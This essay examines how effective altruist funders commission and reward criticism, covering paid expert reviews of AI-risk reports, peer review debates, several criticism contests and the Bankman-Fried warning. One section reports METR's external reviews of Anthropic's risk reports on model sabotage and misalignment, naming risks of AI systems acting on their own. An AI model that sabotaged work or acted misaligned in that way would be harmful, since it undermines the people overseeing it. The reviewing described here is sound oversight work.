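Open Philanthropy paid for the superforecasters through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. Twenty-one of them reviewed Carlsmith's report and answered further questions about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contract came to $11,000 per forecaster, including the company's own costs, compared with the $200 fee for each critic in the Red Team Challenge in psychology. Open Philanthropy also added a question about the multi-stage fallacy, which asked whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a different figure from the one they would have given directly.

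The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of his argument and far less worried about the second. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his figure. For the last three they multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his. They apparently expected people to build dangerous systems and then correct the problems. (Medians from a group need not multiply to the median of its overall estimates, so the gap between 0.2% and 1% in the table isn't necessarily an error.)

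Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat towards their view, but not heavily. He gave three reasons. The written arguments he had read so far hadn't persuaded him much. He was unsure how far to defer to bare numbers from people whose record on long-range questions is less proven. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider AI less dangerous than he does.

Each reason is sensible, but someone determined not to change his mind could give all three after almost any result. The last two also applied before Open Philanthropy signed the contract. An organisation paying for forecasts could address this by writing down in advance how much each possible answer would change its view.

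### Did the reviews change anything?

In 2022 the forum writer nostalgebraist argued that they had not. Nostalgebraist was responding to a prize that the Future Fund, another funder, had offered for arguments that would change its views on AI. Nostalgebraist thought experts would be more willing to enter if the Fund explained why earlier expert criticism had failed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, had cited its reports and the reviews of them, and had written that he believed more strongly than before that this could be the most important century in history.

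According to nostalgebraist, all three reviews of the semi-informative priors report were strongly negative, meaning that anyone who agreed with them would not use the report's reasoning as Karnofsky did. Two of the academic economists' three reviews of the explosive growth report were also strongly negative. The reviews of Cotra's report were mostly milder.

Davidson answered that he had replied to each review. He said that two reviews of the priors report, one by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and one by Alan Hájek and Strasser, objected that it was too precise and used a single probability, not that its estimate was too high or too low. He accepted that two economists thought explosive growth much less likely than he did.

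Davidson describes Hájek's and Strasser's objections fairly. They objected to a final figure as precise as 7.3% for such a vague question, and wanted a wider range or no precise probability at all. Halpern called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, and said that if the goal was a single estimate, this one was probably as reasonable as any other. But he also wrote that he wouldn't bet money on the conclusions, and that the big gap was any account of how to make decisions with them. His criticism is much closer to nostalgebraist's complaint than to an objection about decimal places.

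Halpern suggested choosing the option that leaves the least to regret if an unwelcome estimate turns out to be right, giving more weight to the more credible estimates. Davidson replied with an example. Suppose five equally credible estimates of when AGI will arrive, four saying it is far off and one saying it is near, with these payoffs:

| | AGI far off (four estimates) | AGI near (one estimate) | Average payoff | Largest regret |
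|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in AI safety | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Regret is the gap between the payoff received and the best one available in that situation. In this example, someone who follows Halpern's rule invests and someone who maximises the average payoff doesn't, so accepting the criticism would strengthen the case for preparing for AGI. Davidson left a proper comparison of the two rules to future work.

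Nostalgebraist's best example was Hanson, whom Davidson's answer did not mention. Davidson's model treats each year, or each unit of research, as a trial that might produce AGI. Hanson argued that if the true probability is bunched around some later date, the model will be furthest off on the earliest dates. He would have trusted it more for a median date than for the chance of AGI arriving unusually soon. Davidson mainly used it to estimate that chance, so Hanson was objecting to the conclusion itself.

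The economist Benjamin Jones praised the growth report as balanced and clear, but thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth rose tenfold in the past, from 0.3% to 3%, so it could rise tenfold again. Jones pointed out that the ratio depends heavily on the starting figure. If early growth was 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. History shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

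He also expected bottlenecks. As farmers became much more productive, food became cheap, and farming shrank from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent. The work people still do slowly then limits growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

Davidson agreed that the ratio was fragile and said he would rely on it less. He still thought it a fair answer to anyone who rejects 30% growth out of hand, because an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth the same way. In his published summary, he gave explosive growth this century at least a 10% chance.

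Davidson answered his critics and sometimes conceded points, but nostalgebraist was right that the conclusions Open Philanthropy relied on stayed the same despite some serious objections. That doesn't prove that anyone ignored the reviews, since a good reply can answer an objection without changing the conclusion. Publishing both the reviews and the replies at least let outsiders check whether the objections had been answered.

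### Whether a journal would do better

Thorstad set out the case for peer review in 2023. A journal's editor chooses expert reviewers, usually keeps their names from the author, and can refuse to publish until the author addresses their objections. Open Philanthropy told authors who their reviewers were, paid the reviewers, and was almost certain to publish the report whatever the reviews said. Thorstad argued that reviewers who want to stay on good terms with a funder will soften their criticism, especially if the reviews are public. He had never heard of Open Philanthropy dropping a report after bad reviews.

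The published reviews include strong disagreement. Thorstad put the probability of the catastrophe Carlsmith describes at 0.00002%, and the economist Dietrich Vollrath described the chance of explosive growth as "Like 0% low". But two of Carlsmith's reviewers asked for anonymity, and a third, an economist, declined to let him publish the review in that format. Publicity clearly matters to some reviewers, and readers can't see what the named critics left out.

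Thorstad's evidence that peer review works is limited too. He cites studies in which better reviewer scores predicted more citations, both for papers submitted to four leading economics journals and for US medical research grants. But citations measure influence more than accuracy, and a reviewer can recognise an influential paper without correcting anything in it. He also cites a survey in which 89% of researchers said that review had improved their last published paper. The survey is more direct evidence, but these researchers were judging a system in which they had succeeded.

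Bouchard (2026), in *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, proposes a middle option in which effective altruist organisations pay outside experts to review drafts or, better still, research proposals, while it is still easy to change course. In the comments, a mathematician estimated that her last review took 10 to 15 hours, worth perhaps 300 to 500 in salary, and that journals usually take at least six months over the whole process. One of the economists who reviewed Davidson's growth report spent about seven hours on it. The Unjournal already commissions public evaluations from outside experts and has completed more than 55 sets of them.

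Thorstad asked what an organisation would do if the reviews were negative, since Open Philanthropy had not always acted on them. Bouchard agreed that commissioning reviews and then ignoring them would be pointless. Paying reviewers doesn't ensure that anyone acts on their reviews, so someone other than the author would need the power to delay publication, or at least to demand a written answer to each major objection.

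Other commenters on *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* were less keen on journals. One said that several organisations had put considerable effort into conventional peer review and been disappointed by the delays and the difficulty of finding relevant experts. The commenter's main example is weak evidence because it came from memory and may be wrong.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

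The AI company Anthropic now has outsiders review its conclusions about how dangerous its models are, a practice it began with a pilot in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low. Anthropic shared drafts with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then published the report on the same day as an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

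More recent reviews came after release. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was public by mid-August, when SiliconANGLE covered it in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR's review of one section followed on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

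This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, whereas in peer review the critics can block the authors. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed these terms and said that Anthropic cut nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. For a later review of another section, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR more access and could remove only non-public information. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

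An earlier review shows why a critic's agreement with a conclusion doesn't validate the argument for it. In May 2026 METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but relied largely on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It found that a staff survey was too small and poorly framed to reveal much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

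## Offering prizes for criticism: the 2022 EA Forum contest

Anyone could enter the EA Forum's Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, and most of the winners criticised published work or established practice instead of drafts. The contest therefore tested the community's conclusions after release, when funders had already spent money based on some of them.

### How it ran

Lizka Vaintrob of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, organised the contest with Fin Moorhouse and Joshua Teperowski Monrad. They suggested the idea in March 2022 and launched the contest on 1 June. *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) argued that the world gets less good criticism than it needs. Checking someone else's facts is often thankless. A company that never makes a profit eventually fails, but a charity can keep raising money without achieving much, so somebody has to look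 for its mistakes.

The organisers set aside $100,000 for prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000. They offered a separate $100,000 for work likely to cause a very significant change of course in effective altruism. Judges were to consider how far an entry had changed their minds about something important, and whether it was critical, important, constructive, transparent, informed by existing replies, novel and focused. Someone who checked a report and found it sound could still win.

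Entries closed on 1 September, and the panel announced the results a month later. It received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. Three authors shared $65,000 for the top four entries, seven runners-up got $5,000 each, and 20 honourable mentions got $1,000 each. Nobody won the separate $100,000 prize. The judges cast nearly 800 votes, an average of just over two per entry, so some honourable mentions depended on only two people's scores.

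Vaintrob and colleagues stated in the announcement that the money came from the FTX Future Fund, through a programme that let people outside the fund recommend grants. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's largest donors.

### What three of the winners found

Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research charity, examined GiveWell's estimate of the value of treating children for parasitic worms. GiveWell had assumed that the long-term benefits stay constant, but the researchers argued that the benefits should shrink over time. Over a 40-year working life, a benefit that falls by 1% a year adds up to 17% less than one that stays level.

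GiveWell largely accepted this criticism. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022*, GiveWell estimated that the correction would make deworming 10–30% less cost-effective. If it had known earlier, it would have directed $2 million to $8 million less to deworming, out of the $55 million it had given since late 2019. The contest judges thought the critics might have overestimated the decay and gave them an honourable mention, one of the contest's smallest prizes, although their entry had the clearest effect on spending.

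Alex Bates won $25,000 for two entries. The larger one reviewed GiveWell's whole cost-effectiveness model. Bates rebuilt the model and found some minor errors and a confusing layout, but the main objection was that GiveWell did not analyse how uncertain its results were. The judges admired the work but weren't sure it should change which charities GiveWell recommends.

Noah Haber, who won a contest GiveWell ran that autumn, showed how ignoring uncertainty can misdirect money. Suppose a funder knows that programme A is worth exactly 10 units of value per dollar. Programme B is worth 8, but the evidence is poor, so the funder's estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 12. A funder who always picks the higher estimate will choose B half the time, expecting 12 and getting 8. Choosing the highest estimate favours programmes whose estimates are too high, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

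In December 2023 GiveWell said it planned to add Monte Carlo simulations, which run a model many times with randomly drawn inputs to show the range of possible results. It then published checks that varied one input at a time, which can't show the overall uncertainty. When a forum user asked about this, the GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen agreed that the promised ranges were missing and said GiveWell would add them. But GiveWell still did not plan to adopt the critics' solution of basing grants on these ranges, because it preferred to make sceptical adjustments to the individual inputs.

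Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Cotra's biological anchors report. One of Cotra's methods treats the computation that evolution used to produce human brains as a rough upper limit on what AGI would need. Lin objected that programmers could repeat evolution's search only if they knew what to search through. Nobody knew how to specify a set of possible designs that contains AGI and is small enough to search efficiently, so AGI might need more computation than the supposed limit. Lin also questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 would scale up to AGI.

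One judge became less convinced by the evolutionary estimate. The panel complained mainly that Lin showed where Cotra's argument was incomplete but did not help readers who had to make decisions anyway. Carlsmith and Davidson had answered their commissioned reviewers in writing, but the contest rules did not require the people criticised to reply.

### The warning about Bankman-Fried

One losing entry later attracted more attention than most of the winners. Its author, writing as Sven Rone, argued that effective altruism had failed to recognise its conflicts of interest, and that relying on a few very rich donors gave the movement a reason to adopt political and moral positions that suited them. Rone's main example was 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably and had a conflict of interest because of his donations. Rone advised readers to be sceptical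 of what the movement said about Bankman-Fried, FTX and cryptocurrency.

When the panel announced the results, one judge listed the entry among several that had not won a prize but were worth reading. The judge disagreed with some of its claims but thought the risk of depending on a few funders was important, and probably not limited to Bankman-Fried and crypto. FTX collapsed about six weeks later, and a jury eventually convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

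Rone had not predicted any of that. The entry was about how a donor's money can bias the people who receive it, and did not suggest that FTX was insolvent or misusing its customers' deposits. Another forum user came closer in a comment on the results, asking whether some of Bankman-Fried's wealth came from fees on scams and money laundering, and why the movement wasn't more curious about it. But this commenter suspected FTX of profiting from other people's crimes, and did not suggest that it was taking its own customers' money.

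There is no sign that anyone acted on either warning before the collapse. If 80,000 Hours and other groups had taken Rone's advice, they might have disclosed their conflicts and been less embarrassed in November, but FTX's customers would still have lost their money. The organisers had also cautioned entrants against criticising a specific individual's actions or motives, especially without asking the person first. That rule sensibly protects people from personal attacks, but it discouraged anyone from investigating the contest's benefactor.

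### Which criticism was welcome

Months before FTX collapsed, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022) that the organisers were inviting only comfortable criticism. He praised one criterion, whether an entry had changed a judge's mind, and wanted the panel to use nothing else. He thought the list of virtues would put off the most important critics, because someone who has found a serious problem but no solution may keep quiet if the judges want constructive entries. He also listed 21 assumptions, from utilitarianism to veganism, that he thought the contest mostly took for granted, and objected that all the judges were insiders.

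He was particularly suspicious of the organisers' assurance that entrants need not disagree with the work they examined. But the organisers had good reason to give it. In the comments on their *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (2022), two forum users had warned that paying for criticism would push people towards negative conclusions whatever they found. Moorhouse agreed to make clear that the contest would reward careful investigation whatever its conclusion. Without that assurance, an honest fact-checker who found no errors would have earned nothing.

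The objection to insider judges is harder to dismiss. One organiser replied to a similar complaint that well-connected judges showed major organisations were taking the contest seriously, and that people who know a field are best placed to spot underrated criticism. Both points are fair, but such judges are also likely to share the field's blind spots. However, the panel gave Mowshowitz an honourable mention even though many of its members disagreed with him.

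Scott Alexander, another blogger, defended narrow criticism in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, which Zabel (2022) excerpted on the forum. His examples included a later runner-up in the contest, Nuño Sempere's review of $200 million in Open Philanthropy grants for criminal justice reform. Sempere used a rough model to estimate that the grants had done less good than the funder's spending on global health. Alexander could not have guessed that conclusion in advance, could name people it would upset, and could see what to do about it. He thought none of this was true of sweeping complaints, such as that effective altruists are too individualistic.

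Alexander compared criticism of effective altruism to criticism of theories in physics. Newton's theory of gravity came into doubt because its prediction for Mercury's orbit was off by about forty arc-seconds per century, and nobody could have replaced it just by calling it inelegant. Similarly, he suggested, a hundred dull, specific mistakes might reveal what is wrong with effective altruism as a whole. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he wrote the essay because he expected someone to argue that organisations accept specific criticism to avoid sweeping criticism, and Mowshowitz did write something like that.

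Sempere's case also shows the limits of specific criticism after release. Open Philanthropy had already cancelled the programme, so the most useful remaining lesson was how to stop such a programme sooner. A specific entry can still miss the most important problem. Rone named a donor and a charity, but the fraud was in FTX's accounts, which no entrant could see.

The winners suggest that the contest favoured narrower work. In 2025 a forum user called Yarrow, commenting on Vandaele's *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism* (2025), counted only four of the 31 winners as the kind of criticism a sceptical outsider would make. The count is subjective and relied on the panel's summaries, and Yarrow did not mean that the other 27 were bad. Rewarding people for rebuilding spreadsheets is useful to someone who wants errors in research found, but less useful to someone who wants to know whether the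 movement's basic premises are wrong.

A judge who read 170 of the entries gave another explanation in *What I learned from the criticism contest*. Fundamental criticism seldom changes readers' minds immediately, but it makes them notice a problem slightly more each time it comes up, until about three years later they think differently and no longer remember why. That may be right, but it is almost impossible to check, because there would be just as little evidence of influence if readers had ignored the criticism.

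The same judge found that most entrants repeated one another and that some of their points dated back to 2011. Academics often criticised a version of effective altruism that was years out of date. The contest also led people to frame ordinary disagreements and small improvements as formal "Criticisms", which made them sound more hostile than they were. The judge thought the best criticism of the period was never entered because it would have looked unseemly for its author to win.

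Mowshowitz eventually decided that his post had largely failed, since he did not think it had changed minds. A reader replied that the post had aged very well, because the contest had done nothing to prevent the FTX disaster and had passed over the one entry that hinted at it. This is a harsh standard for an essay contest, but the organisers had hoped to correct the movement's course, and no entry they rewarded addressed its largest error that year.

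### Later contests

The forum contest appears to have been held only once, but two funders soon ran narrower contests about their own conclusions. GiveWell opened its Change Our Mind Contest in September 2022, and Open Philanthropy opened one about its views on AI in March 2023.

| | EA Forum, 2022 | GiveWell, 2022 | Open Philanthropy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Any idea, practice or organisation in effective altruism | GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses | Its views on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be |
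| Judges | Panel from several organisations | GiveWell | Open Philanthropy employees |
| Entries | 341 | 49 | 135 |
| Prizes for entries | $120,000 for 31 | $99,500 for all 49 | $225,000 for six |

GiveWell accepted only entries that proposed a change that could materially affect its results. Everyone whose entry met this standard received at least $500, so a careful critic could be paid without outperforming other entrants. GiveWell also gave the Happier Lives Institute $20,000 for the deworming critique, which had helped inspire the contest.

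A GiveWell researcher read every entry, picked out 100 suggestions, and set up a system to track what the organisation would do about each, which makes them much harder to forget. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, who shared first place with Haber, proposed changes to GiveWell's analysis of water chlorination. GiveWell expected these changes to shift its estimate for one programme by very roughly 5–10%. Overall, it thought the contest might lead it to move money between programmes but was unlikely to lead it to add or remove any recommended charity.

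Some entrants couldn't follow GiveWell's spreadsheets, so they proposed things it was already doing. Others pointed to a part of its bed net analysis that it already knew was badly structured. GiveWell found even these entries useful, since they showed where its work was unclear and which known problems to fix first. An organisation that judges criticism of itself has a conflict of interest, but it also knows its own models and can correct them.

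Open Philanthropy (2023) described its contest as the "spiritual successor" to the AI competition that the Future Fund had left unfinished. Each entrant had to answer one of two set questions, about timelines or risk, and the judges looked for considerations that changed their own beliefs. This is close to the single test Mowshowitz had wanted, though the judges were again insiders.

One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an argument from interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone far richer or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to pay higher rates. Rates were too low for that, so either the markets were wrong or such AI was not coming soon. Critics replied that most investors had not considered the possibility, which would make their expectations poor evidence.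 Others thought the rates were still some evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) named the six winners of a contest with $225,000 in prizes. When a reader asked how far the winning entries had shifted Open Philanthropy's position, Schukraft replied that the entries had not collectively moved the judges "a ton", and that staff held a range of views anyway. Mowshowitz and others asked which arguments the judges had found persuasive. Without knowing that, readers could not tell which arguments had changed the judges' minds and which the judges had rejected but thought well put.

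Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, and called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. The tournament had finished months before the contest opened and was not an entry.
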